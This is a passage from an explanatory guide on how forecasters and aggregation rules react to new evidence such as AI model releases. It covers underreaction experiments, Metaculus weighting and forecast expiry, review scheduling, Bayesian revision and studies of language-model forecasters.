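In the laboratory, researchers can measure underreaction directly because they know what the evidence warrants. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied how people notice that a situation has changed. A computer drew balls from an urn containing mostly red balls, and at any draw it could switch permanently to an urn containing mostly blue ones. The 40 participants knew the proportions (from 60:40 to 90:10) and the chance of a switch (from 2% to 20% per draw). After each draw, they gave the probability that the switch had happened.

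A blue ball should have raised the typical forecast by 16 points, but it raised it by 8. Participants moved their forecasts too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings. The shortfall was largest when the balls were most informative and switches most common, where they moved their forecasts 12 points instead of 23. When the balls were least informative and switches rarest, they moved them 2 points instead of 6.

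Massey and Wu explain this by "system neglect", meaning that people respond to the signal and give too little weight to how reliable it is and how often things change. The first experiment supports this only partly, because the 2-point move was an even smaller fraction of what it should have been. A later experiment, in which 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, gives stronger evidence. The students should have started predicting blue once the blue urn became more likely than the red one. With informative balls and frequent switches, they waited on average until the probability of the blue urn was 90%. With uninformative balls and rare switches, they first predicted blue when it was 11%. Random guessing could explain some of the early predictions, but not the long wait.

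Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, concentrated on the strength of the evidence. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. When the decks were almost balanced, people reacted as if the card were twice as informative as it was. When the suits were more unequal, they reacted too little. The change came where a card pointed to the right deck 64% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted this formula:

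perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), that the evidence justifies. In the hacking-test example, the evaluator's result justified a move from 30% to 80%, but by this formula a typical participant would move only to 68%. If she had started at 20%, the same result would have justified a move to 70%, but she would have moved only to 56%, below the government's 60% trigger. A rumour that justified a move from 30% to 32% would take her to 33%.

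Augenblick and colleagues also found this pattern outside card games. They asked 500 basketball fans for the chance of winning at various points in an imaginary game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth. The researchers also applied the movement test to stock-index options and found too much movement until about two weeks before a contract expired, then too little or about the right amount. Because overreaction and underreaction can cancel out, an auditor should run the test separately for days with major news and days without.

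The explanation assumes that people notice the news and know whether it should raise or lower their forecast. If they can't tell, they are likely to stay close to their old forecast.

### What kind of signal is a model release?

How strong the evidence from a release is depends on the question. Suppose the question is whether any public model will pass a particular test this year, and a developer publishes a score just below the pass mark. The score is strong evidence, its direction is obvious, and the field changes often. Both sets of experiments found the most underreaction, measured in points, under these conditions. The same score is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a disaster by 2040, and the experiments suggest that people who notice it will change their forecasts too much.

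Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that in surveys of economic forecasters, underreaction is more common at short horizons and for quantities whose changes persist. Increases in a record benchmark score persist by definition, since the record can't fall.

Whether people react too little also depends on what they are asked to judge. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when judging the hidden state behind the signals and overreacted when forecasting the next outcome. After a model release, forecasters might therefore be too slow to accept that progress has sped up, yet expect too much from the next model.

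Some releases are also noisier than they look. A developer's demonstration may use selected examples, and a single time-horizon estimate can have an interval whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts that people overreact when signals are noisy and the situation is complex. The forecasters who cut their median from 27% to 7% after one small laboratory trial may have overreacted in this way.

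Forecasters may react to very prominent news without the usual delay. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little sign of slow updating in economic forecasts shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Forecasters might also update quickly when a famous AI model is released, but more slowly when an evaluator reports on a less famous model three weeks after its release.

None of these experiments involved AI forecasters, so an auditor should check whether their findings apply to releases. One way is to apply the correlation test to releases alone, comparing how far each forecast moved in the first week with how far it moved over the following month. If the second change tends to be in the same direction as the first, forecasters are reacting too slowly. The auditor should count all the questions affected by one release as a single group, because they share the same news. With a dozen major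 releases a year, that leaves only a dozen independent observations a year, enough to detect severe underreaction but not mild underreaction.

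## Combining forecasts of different ages

In the hacking-test example, the average reached 60% only when the twelfth of twenty forecasters revised. Whoever computes the aggregate can shorten that wait by giving old forecasts less weight or leaving them out. The aggregate then depends on fewer people, so a few careless forecasts can move it.

### Recent forecasts or a large crowd

Suppose that k of n forecasters have revised since some news arrived, and that the news justified moving the forecast by d. Each person's forecast also has a random error with standard deviation σ. If the operator averages all n forecasts, more of the random error cancels out, but the people who haven't revised hold the average back by (1 − k/n)d. If she averages only the k revised forecasts, nothing holds the average back, but more random error remains. Leaving out the old forecasts gives a smaller expected squared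 error when

d² > σ²n / (k(n − k))

In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay studied 650 Metaculus questions and found that forecasts on the same question had an average standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If σ is 18 points and 2 of 20 forecasters have revised, the operator should leave out the other 18 forecasts when the news justifies a change of more than about 13 points. Once five have revised, that threshold falls to about 9 points. Two fresh forecasts are therefore much better than an average of all twenty after a release that justifies a move from 30% to 80%, but the average of all twenty is better in a month with little news.

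The break-even points are probably a little too high, because the 18 points include real changes of opinion while the questions were open. The formula also ignores errors that everyone shares, such as misreading a test result, which don't cancel out when the operator includes more people.

### How many people must revise

The simplest rule gives every standing forecast equal weight. Under exponential decay, each forecast counts for a fixed percentage less than the next newer one. An operator can also keep only the latest 20% of forecasts. According to Hassoun and colleagues, *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein et al., 2023) suggests both decay and the 20% rule, on the assumption that forecasts tend to improve over time. Metaculus weights forecasts by their order of entry.

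The table shows how many people must revise before the median moves to their new forecast, if each person has one standing forecast and everyone who revises enters the same number. The decay rate is 10% per forecast.

| Rule | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11 | 51 | 501 |
| Latest 20% | 3 | 11 | 101 |
| Order of entry (Metaculus) | 5 | 13 | 42 |
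| Exponential decay | 6 | 7 | 7 |

At this rate of decay, the newest seven forecasts carry more than half the weight whether there are 100 forecasters or 1,000, so recruiting more people doesn't make the aggregate steadier. Under Metaculus's rule, the number of forecasts that carry half the weight grows as more people take part, but much more slowly than with equal weights.

In the hacking-test example, the fifth revised forecast would have raised Metaculus's median from 30% to 80%. If eight forecasters had revised by 24 May, this median would have passed 60% by then, at least three weeks before the simple average did. But five forecasters who misread the evaluator's report in the same way would also have triggered the government's plan.

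### Metaculus's weights

Metaculus' *FAQ* describes how the site computes its main aggregate, the Community Prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the steps are:

1. Keep only each person's most recent forecast. By default, leave out bots.
2. Number these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest).
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. Line the forecasts up from lowest to highest and add up their weights. The forecast at which the running total passes half is the weighted median.

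With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The 50th has a weight of about 1,180 and the oldest 2.7, so the newest counts about 19 times as much as the 50th. The weights total about 407,600. The newest 12 forecasts account for 49.8% of that total and the newest 13 for 52.7%, so 13 people must revise.

The weights seem to help. On 899 Metaculus questions, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives the unweighted median a Brier score of 0.134. In a separate comparison on 856 questions, the median with Metaculus's weights scored 0.121. The question sets differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the weights help.

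Adjusting for each forecaster's record added very little to this. Until November 2024, Metaculus maintained a second aggregate that used a model to calibrate and weight each forecaster. For questions that resolved in 2021, it scored 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

### Automatic withdrawal

Metaculus weights forecasts by their order, not their dates. If nobody has added or updated a forecast on a question for a year, the newest forecast still has the most weight. Letting forecasts expire can remove such old ones.

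Metaculus now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or confirms it. Forecasters can change the percentage in their settings, and they get an email reminder before the withdrawal date. After withdrawal, the forecast no longer counts towards the aggregate, and the forecaster earns no further score on the question until they forecast again. They keep the score they have already earned.

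The stated purpose of automatic withdrawal is to reduce the effect of stale forecasts on the forecaster's own accuracy and on the Community Prediction. Metaculus already let people withdraw forecasts by hand. *The state of Metaculus*, from February 2025, presented this option as being for forecasters who don't want to be "on the hook" for updates. Automatic withdrawal is stricter because it removes a person's forecast if they do nothing.

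The feature was much discussed and may have been contentious. On 18 June 2025, Metaculus announced "important updates" to it. The announcement drew 70 comments, nearly twice as many as any other item listed in Metaculus' *News* between February and October that year.

One objection to expiring forecasts is the workload. On a question that is open for a year, a forecast expires after about 36 days, so someone with forecasts on 100 such questions would have to update or confirm them about a thousand times a year. Even a forecaster whose estimate stays at 2% loses part of her score if she doesn't keep confirming it.

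The 10% rule also fits AI questions badly. On a five-year question, a forecast counts for six months, during which METR's longest time horizon would more than triple at a doubling time of 3.6 months. On a 30-day question, a forecast expires after three days, even if there has been no news. Because expiry depends on age, a forecast entered the day before a major release stays in the aggregate as long as one entered the day after. The rule is good at removing forecasts that people have abandoned, but much worse at removing those that a release has just made outdated.

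Expiry can also move the aggregate when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%. Such shifts might not matter much over many questions if people dropped out at random, but they probably don't. People who think a capability is far off may lose interest sooner than those who expect it any day, and the aggregate would then rise as the sceptics' forecasts expired.

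### Finding the point at which opinion changed

The rules described so far fix in advance how quickly old forecasts lose weight. Hassoun and colleagues instead use the forecasts to estimate when opinion last changed, and give most of the weight to forecasts entered since then. They call the method kairosis, after a Greek word for a critical moment.

The method divides the range from 0% to 100% into five equal bins. For each point in the sequence of forecasts, it counts the forecasts in each bin before and after that point, and calculates how probable those counts would be if the earlier and later forecasts came from different distributions. The calculation favours points where the later forecasts cluster in a few bins.

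Suppose that six forecasts arrive in the order 25%, 30%, 35%, 70%, 75%, 75%. The first three fall in the bin from 20% to 40% and the last three in the bin from 60% to 80%. If one distribution produced all six, and every set of bin probabilities was equally likely beforehand, this pattern would have a probability of 1 in 4,200. If separate distributions produced the first three and the last three, its probability would be 1/35 × 1/35, or 1 in 1,225. The forecasts therefore favour a change after the third one by about 3.4 to 1. (The full method treats the earlier group a little differently, because old forecasts may span several changes of opinion.)

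Hassoun and colleagues combine this evidence with a starting assumption that there is a 10% chance of a change between any two consecutive forecasts. If R forecasts have arrived so far, the probability that the latest change came at forecast r is proportional to

0.1 × 0.9^(R − r) × (probability of the earlier counts) × (probability of the later counts)

Each forecast's weight is the probability that opinion last changed before the forecast was made. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the last change was in January, a 70% chance that it was on 10 May and a 20% chance that it was on 1 June. A forecast from February would then get a weight of 0.1, one from late May 0.8 and one from mid-June 1. The aggregate is the weighted median. If the forecasts contain no clear change, the weights stay close to exponential decay.

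The paper's main example is a 2017 question on whether Donald Trump would be US president in 2019. A burst of higher forecasts arrived in early August. Later forecasts got weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones got less than 0.25. The burst coincided with news that Trump's campaign had given documents to a Senate committee, though Hassoun and colleagues can't show that the news caused it.

### The test on 650 questions

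The test questions were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts on average. Hassoun and colleagues computed each aggregate at three points while each question was open (early, middle and late) and averaged the scores. The skill score compares each method with the unweighted median. The median scores 0 by definition, and a perfect forecast would score 1.

| Weighting (median) | Brier score | Skill score |
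|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0 |
| Change-point method | 0.137 | +0.060 |
| Latest 20% | 0.143 | −0.135 |
| Exponential decay, 10% per forecast | 0.151 | −0.211 |

The change-point method was best on both measures, but the skill scores exaggerate the differences. Keeping the latest 20% did no worse than equal weights on the Brier score, yet its skill score is clearly negative, because the skill score divides by the unweighted median's error on each question, and that error can be tiny. Suppose an event doesn't happen, and the unweighted median was 2% while another method gave 4%. The other method's skill score on that question is 1 − 0.0016/0.0004 = −3. If an event does happen, and the other method gave 60% where the unweighted median gave 50%, its skill score is only 1 − 0.16/0.25 = +0.36. It would take nine gains like the second to offset one loss like the first. A forecast of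 50% on every question had an average skill score of −18.7, although its Brier score was only 0.25.

The Brier score is the more relevant of the two for a warning system with a trigger at 60%, because a forecast that slips from 2% to 4% does not trigger a warning. By that measure, the change-point method gained 0.006 and fast decay lost 0.008, both small changes.

The method also depends on the crowd being right. Hassoun and colleagues show several questions where the method accurately followed large swings of opinion but the crowd turned out to be wrong. It needs a lot of forecasts, too. A dashboard with 20 forecasters would often have only weak evidence of a change, like the odds of 3.4 to 1 in the example above. But an operator who follows AI usually knows when a major model came out, so she doesn't need to infer the date from the forecasts. She can compute a second aggregate using only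 forecasts reviewed since the release.

#### Why decay worked in the tournament

The Good Judgment Project's results seem to favour giving forecasts less weight as they age. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, team polls beat prediction markets once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result, which means correcting probabilities that are systematically too close to 50% or too far from it.

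This result reflects the three adjustments together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decay. The polls' advantage was largest at the beginning of long questions, when there are few old forecasts to discount, which suggests that decay wasn't the main reason for it. The polls were also compared with market prices, whereas Hassoun and colleagues compared decay with an unweighted median. Decay could have improved the tournament's polls even if it failed on Metaculus.

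The version that failed also reduced the weight of older forecasts very quickly. The average question in the Metaculus data received about six forecasts a day, so the seven that held more than half the weight covered little more than one day. An operator using this version would discard most of the crowd every day, even without news. Hassoun and colleagues report that this rate of decay was close to the best one for the Brier score. That is hard to reconcile with their table, because very slow decay is almost the same as equal weights, and equal weights scored better (0.143 against 0.151). The change-point method started from the same 10% assumption and did well, presumably because the forecast data could outweigh that assumption when opinion had not changed.

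Hassoun and colleagues could not tell which forecasts came from the same person, so their "equal weights" method included forecasts that people had since replaced. A dashboard that keeps only each person's latest forecast has already removed those, so discounting the rest would help less.

It is still unclear which rule is best for AI questions, where long quiet periods alternate with days of important news. Metaculus's weights are a reasonable default because a moderate number of revisions can move the combined forecast, and the number needed rises as the crowd grows. Fast exponential decay is hard to recommend for a large crowd.

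### When too few people hold the weight

If old forecasts expire, the aggregate can depend on only two or three people. If individual forecasts have random errors of 18 percentage points, the average of three has an error of about 10 points and the average of ten has an error of about 6. Suppose the right forecast is 50% and the government acts when the average reaches 60%. An average of three forecasters would wrongly reach 60% about 17% of the time, and an average of ten would do so about 4% of the time.

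An operator could set a minimum of ten forecasts, for example, and restore the most recently expired ones when there are fewer. This is sensible in a quiet period but can do harm after a release. If three people have revised their forecasts and the other seven forecasts date from before the release, then by the formula at the start of this section, the seven make the average less accurate once the news should move a forecast by more than about 12 points. The operator would then do better to ask more people for forecasts than to restore old ones.

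The people who update most can also have too much influence. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that three users had made 51% of the 9,230 updates in its data, and that one of them had made 34%. These users can dominate an aggregate that counts every entry. Metaculus's rule limits their influence by keeping one forecast per person. With 100 forecasters, the person with the newest forecast has 5.4% of the weight, however often she updates. With ten, she has 20%, so small panels may need a cap on any one person's weight. Bots may need a cap too, if an operator includes them, because a bot that re-enters its forecast every hour would nearly always have the newest one.

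### Rules for confirmations

Any rule that favours recent forecasts has to treat a newly confirmed forecast as recent, or it will penalise people who review a forecast and find nothing to change. However, a click to confirm a forecast is poor evidence that someone has reviewed it.

Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button for confirming a forecast with one click. At that time, confirming didn't affect a forecaster's own score, and Metaculus encouraged it because it should make the aggregate more accurate. Now that Metaculus withdraws forecasts automatically, a forecaster who ignores the reminder stops earning a score, and the quickest way to prevent that is to click without reading anything. One click can also confirm every forecast in a group of related questions.

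Confirming an old forecast without checking for new evidence can do more damage than leaving it alone. Suppose 100 people forecast 30%, a new model comes out, and 13 of them study the results and raise their forecasts to 80%. Under Metaculus's weights, the median rises to 80%. That evening, 13 others get reminders and confirm 30% without having heard of the release. The median returns to 30% because their forecasts are now the newest. If they had ignored the reminders, the median would have stayed at 80%.

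An operator can prevent this by separating the two effects of a confirmation. A click could stop a forecast from expiring but leave its place in the order unchanged. To move it up, the forecaster would have to name the latest evidence she had considered or re-enter her probability without seeing the old one. One sentence on the evidence is probably enough, since a longer form would discourage people who do review their forecasts, and their forecasts would then expire. After a major release, the operator should also switch off group confirmations for questions the release affects.

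The tournament data don't show whether confirmed forecasts are more accurate than neglected ones, but an operator can check this in her own records. For resolved questions, she can compare the Brier scores of forecasts that people confirmed in the weeks after a release with those of forecasts on the same questions that people left alone. If the confirmed forecasts are no more accurate, she has no reason to give them extra weight.

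## Deciding when to refresh and revising after a model release

A weighting rule helps only once somebody has reviewed a forecast. An organisation can schedule reviews at regular intervals (such as every quarter), after events (such as each major model release), or both. Reviewing every forecast daily would keep them all current, but most of the work would go to questions where nothing had changed.

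### The best interval between reviews

Suppose the expected squared gap between a standing forecast and the fully informed one grows by v each month. Each unit of squared gap costs L for every month it lasts, and a review costs c and closes the gap. If reviews are T months apart, the squared gap grows from zero to vT, so it averages vT/2. The total cost per month is:

c/T + LvT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

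T = √(2c/(Lv))

In the earlier example of a quiet question, the informed forecast moved about 2 percentage points a month, so v is 0.02², or 0.0004. The operator can choose L by asking how many hours she would work to avoid a known error. If she would spend five hours to keep a forecast from being off by 10 points for a month, L is 5/0.1², or 500 hours. With a one-hour review, the best interval is √(2/(500 × 0.0004)), or about 3.2 months. If the forecast moves 4 points a month instead of 2, v is four times as large and the interval halves to 1.6 months.

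These inputs are guesses, but they don't need to be precise. Reviewing twice or half as often as is optimal raises the total cost by only 25%, and L has to be wrong by a factor of four to cause an error that large. L should be higher for forecasts near a trigger. If the government acts at 60%, a forecast of 55% should be reviewed more often than one of 5%.

The operator can estimate v from past reviews by dividing the average squared change in the forecast by the number of months between reviews. For a new question, the limit on total movement puts a ceiling on v. If the forecast is 40% and the question has a year to run, v can't average more than 0.24/12, or 0.02 a month, so with the same costs the interval between reviews should be at least about two weeks. For a 3% forecast, the minimum is about 1.3 months.

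Reis (2005), in *Inattentive Producers*, derived the same square root for firms that have to pay to gather information, interpret it and make a new plan. His approximate solution is √(2K/G), where K (c here) is the cost of planning and G (Lv here) is the rate at which the expected loss from following the old plan grows. The result gave a reason for the sticky information that he and Mankiw had earlier assumed.

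Reis also showed that long gaps between reviews can make sense even when each review takes very little effort, because a slightly outdated plan does very little harm at first. In the example above, cutting the review time from an hour to 36 seconds would shorten the best interval only from 3.2 months to about ten days. So a forecast that nobody has reviewed for three months hasn't necessarily been neglected.

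At each review, firms in this model choose the date of the next one, and they learn nothing in between. A large shock therefore doesn't make any of them review early. This would be a bad approach for a forecaster who can see that a new AI model has come out.

### Calendar reviews, event reviews and both

Engineers tracking a changing quantity face a similar choice between measuring at fixed times and measuring whenever the quantity has moved far enough. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) cites a result by Åström and Bernhardsson that measuring in response to movement can be more accurate for the same average number of measurements. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) proves that for a random walk reported with delays, the best rule is to measure when movement reaches a threshold. Without delays,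 such a rule cuts the average squared error to a third of what fixed times give.

A forecaster can't use this rule directly because, unlike a sensor that measures temperature continuously, she doesn't know how far her forecast should have moved until she has done the review. She can learn that something has happened with almost no effort, so she needs a list of events that are likely to matter.

Suppose there are four model releases a year, each justifies changing a forecast by 15 percentage points, up or down, and nothing else justifies a change. Quarterly reviews leave an average squared error of 0.011, because the forecast stays out of date for an average of six weeks after each release. Four reviews, each two days after a release, leave an error of 0.0005 for the same amount of work. Applying the interval rule to the average rate of movement would mean a review about every three weeks,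 and the error would still be more than five times as large as with the four reviews timed to releases.

Model releases tend to come in clusters, so reviews scheduled at regular intervals won't reliably fall just after each one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after 3.6 Flash, according to an Ars Technica story quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If three releases arrive in six weeks and none follow for four months, any fixed interval will be too long for the cluster or too short for the months after it.

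These losses can also help decide which events go on the list. With L at 500 hours, a 15-point error causes a loss of about 11 hours a month, so a one-hour review is worthwhile if it corrects the error at least three days sooner. A 2-point error causes a loss of 0.2 hours a month, so it can wait for the next scheduled review. A reasonable list would include new flagship models, major evaluators' reports, changes to a test's method and corrections to earlier results.

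The operator should also set a maximum time between reviews, because reviews triggered by listed events can miss gradual changes. The forecast probability of an event happening by a deadline should usually fall as time passes without it, and a series of minor releases can add up to a large change even if none of them is on the list. The limit should be based on how quickly forecasts move in quiet months, and in this example it would be about three months.

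### Six steps for a release

1. Record the current forecast before reading any results.
2. Write down what results you expect, and how likely each would be if the threshold is near and if it isn't.
3. Compare the actual result with what you expected.
4. Judge how much of it is independent of evidence you have already used.
5. Revise the forecast.
6. Log the new forecast, the size of the change and the reason for it.

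People who have seen a result easily convince themselves that they expected it. A forecaster who writes down her expectations after seeing a new model's results, rather than before, will tend to find the results unsurprising and conclude that her forecast needn't change.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a public model will pass a dangerous-capability threshold this year, and a developer is about to publish a new model's score on a related test. She considers how likely each range of scores would be if a public model does pass the threshold this year, and how likely it would be if none does.

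| Score on the test | Chance if the threshold is near | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| 30% to 50% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Below 30% | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 8% |

The model scores 55%. Her earlier probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of three to get 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/(9 + 7), or 56%.

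The ratio is only as reliable as the two guesses used to calculate it. With 50% and 25% instead of 60% and 20%, the ratio would be 2 and the revised forecast 46%. AI forecasters have trouble with such guesses too. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI agent that keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. The agent was more accurate than a version that estimated likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule explicitly. A human forecaster may do best to use the arithmetic to check her judgement. If her instinct is 35% and the calculation gives 56%, she should find out which of her assumptions she doesn't believe.

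Step 4 prevents double counting. Suppose an outside evaluator reports a similar score for the same model. If she treated the report as independent evidence with another likelihood ratio of 3, she would move to 79%. But she already knew roughly what the model could do, so the report mainly rules out a mistake by the developer. If, given the first score, the report is only 1.5 times as likely when the threshold is near as when it isn't, she should move to 66%. If the report adds nothing, she should stay at 56%.

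Forecasters should also reread the question during a review. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes cases where an AI agent improved its forecast by questioning whether old evidence was relevant. In one case, the agent discovered late in its research that the market's rules counted only events after the market was created. Similarly, a score reported by the developer may be irrelevant if the question requires an independent test.

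### When a release brings a date closer

Time horizons allow a different calculation. Suppose a government has set its threshold at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. The best model is at 10 hours and the horizon doubles every six months. The remaining time is:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

If the horizon doubles every six months, going from 10 to 40 hours takes two doublings, or 12 months. Suppose a developer then releases a model with a horizon of 20 hours. One doubling is left, which takes six months at the old rate, or four if the horizon now doubles every four months.

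How much a 20-hour result should change the forecast depends on when the model is released. If the release comes six months after the 10-hour measurement, the result matches the trend exactly and the expected date of the threshold doesn't change. If it comes after only one month, when the trend predicted about 11 hours, the expected date moves five months earlier. A forecaster who hadn't written down the predicted figure could easily mistake the first case for a surprise.

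The forecaster needs separate evidence for the faster doubling time. If a model's measured horizon is too high by chance, the model looks closer to the threshold than it is and progress looks faster, so using the measurement for both purposes counts the same error twice. If the true horizon is 15 hours, the remaining time is 8.5 months at the old rate. Because the interval around one model's horizon can be very wide, the forecaster should rely on the faster rate only after results from several models support it.

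To turn the date into a probability, she also needs to allow for error. Suppose the year ends in seven months, and the errors in her date estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of four months. Just before the release, her probability that a model reaches 40 hours by the end of the year is 11%. Afterwards it is 60% if she assumes a six-month doubling time and 77% if she assumes a four-month one. Her forecast is therefore either right at the government's 60% trigger or well above it, depending on a growth rate that she can't determine from one release.

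### Avoiding overreaction

Launch-day scores usually come from the developer, who chooses which test results to publish and how much computing time to allow. The model may also have seen the test questions, or close copies, during training, in which case a high score partly measures memory. And some scores are lucky, like the earlier programming result, which rested on 15 problems.

The forecaster can adjust the ratio for these possibilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of contamination in the example above, and a contaminated test has a 90% chance of giving a score above 50% whether or not the threshold is near. The chance of a high score is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 if the threshold is near, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 if it isn't. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.7, and she should move to 42% instead of 56%. If an evaluator later gets the same result with unpublished questions,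 she can move the rest of the way to 56%.

It is better to make a provisional revision on launch day, and set a date to review it, than to wait for the evaluator's results. Leaving the forecast at 30% for a month implies that the evidence so far doesn't justify a change, and 30% is probably a worse estimate than 42%.

If someone later corrects the score, the log saves the forecaster from having to reconstruct the ratios from memory. Suppose the score moved her forecast from 30% to 56%, and unrelated evidence with a ratio of 2 then moved it to 72%. If the developer withdraws the score, she should divide the odds by 3, the ratio she logged for it. This gives 46% rather than the original 30%, because the other evidence still stands. If the corrected score turns out to be below 30%, she also multiplies the odds by 0.2 and ends at 15%.

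Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example of resisting dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had not signalled a stop, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and chose the example, so it doesn't show how often leaving a forecast unchanged is correct. On AI questions in recent years, forecasters have more often erred by not updating than by overreacting.

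### Forecasts prepared in advance

The table of test scores above already gives conditional forecasts of 56% if the score is above 50%, 30% if it is in the middle range and 8% if it is lower. The forecaster can enter them before the release. If all 20 forecasters in the hacking-test example had done so, the operator could have computed a new average on the day the evaluator published, instead of waiting 35 days for it to reach 60%.

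As with the evaluator's result earlier, the forecaster should check that her conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability she gives each score, average to her current forecast, as they do here.

Forecasters may not stand by the conditional forecasts they entered. These forecasts go out of date like any others, and other news can also arrive along with the result. The operator could treat the new average as provisional and give forecasters a week to confirm or change their numbers.

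A conditional forecast describes what a result would indicate, which can differ from what it would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad, so its victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. Predictive information is what forecasters need when they update a forecast after a test result. A government that wants to know whether a new safeguard would reduce the risk needs a causal estimate, which these forecasts don't supply.

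People should probably still write the conditional forecasts. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

### AI forecasters as daily updaters

An AI forecaster can research a question every day. The more successful bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question to run, according to a review by Metaculus. At that price, running 100 questions daily would cost about $51,000 a year. If an hour of a person's time costs $100, replacing the one-hour review with a $1.40 run shortens the best interval for the quiet question from 3.2 months to about 11 days. Daily runs are therefore hard to justify for quiet questions, but they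 make more sense for forecasts near a trigger or for catching events that nobody put on the list.

The evidence on whether language models revise forecasts properly is mostly discouraging. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) introduced a test called EvolveCast. They matched 203 Metaculus questions with news from the time to make 1,613 pairs, and asked models for a probability with and without the news. They then compared the change in the models' probabilities with the change in Metaculus's community forecast.

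The best model agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same only 35% of the time. Another model's agreement rose from 34% to 49% when it was asked for the direction without a probability, so the models could often interpret the news but not turn it into a suitable change in the forecast. The two larger models tended to change their forecasts too little, and the smallest too much. Giving them all the news since the question opened, instead of just the latest item, made the two larger models perform worse.

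EvolveCast is a poor guide to the best current systems, though. It tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The models gave probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could hardly express a change of 3 percentage points. The crowd's own response to the news may also have been late or wrong.

In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) tested seven stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold. The models forecast first with no information and then with increasingly full briefings written by another AI model. When the briefing model had no access to the outcome, the average probability the forecasting models gave to the actual outcome rose from 52% to 57%. When it had access to the outcome but was instructed not to reveal it, the average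 rose to 69%.

This is weak evidence that the models underreact, because the blind briefings may have contained little useful information. It is better evidence that operators should test bots on articles published at the time of a release. An audit had found explicit hints of the outcome in fewer than 2% of cases, yet the choice of facts was apparently enough to guide the models. An operator who tests a bot on last year's releases using summaries written this year will probably overestimate how well it responds to news.

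*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models the same evidence in different orders and combinations, and found that accurate forecasting did not guarantee consistent revision. When one version of the model Qwen3 was given a supporting and an opposing finding together, its response differed from the sum of its responses to each alone by about 7.5 decibans. That is a factor of 5.7 in the odds, enough to move a forecast from 50% to 85%. An operator can check whether order affects her own bot by shuffling the articles and running it again.

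#### Fresh forecasts instead of revisions

A bot doesn't have to revise well if it can make a good new forecast from scratch each day, and bots have a much better record at this than at revising. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

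These tournaments measure only new forecasts. Metaculus notes that, unlike its Market Pulse series, its regular bot tournaments don't require bots to update their forecasts. The results are therefore better evidence for asking a bot for a new forecast every day than for letting it adjust yesterday's.

Other comparisons suggest the same, with reservations. de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts in that comparison were old, and Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts.

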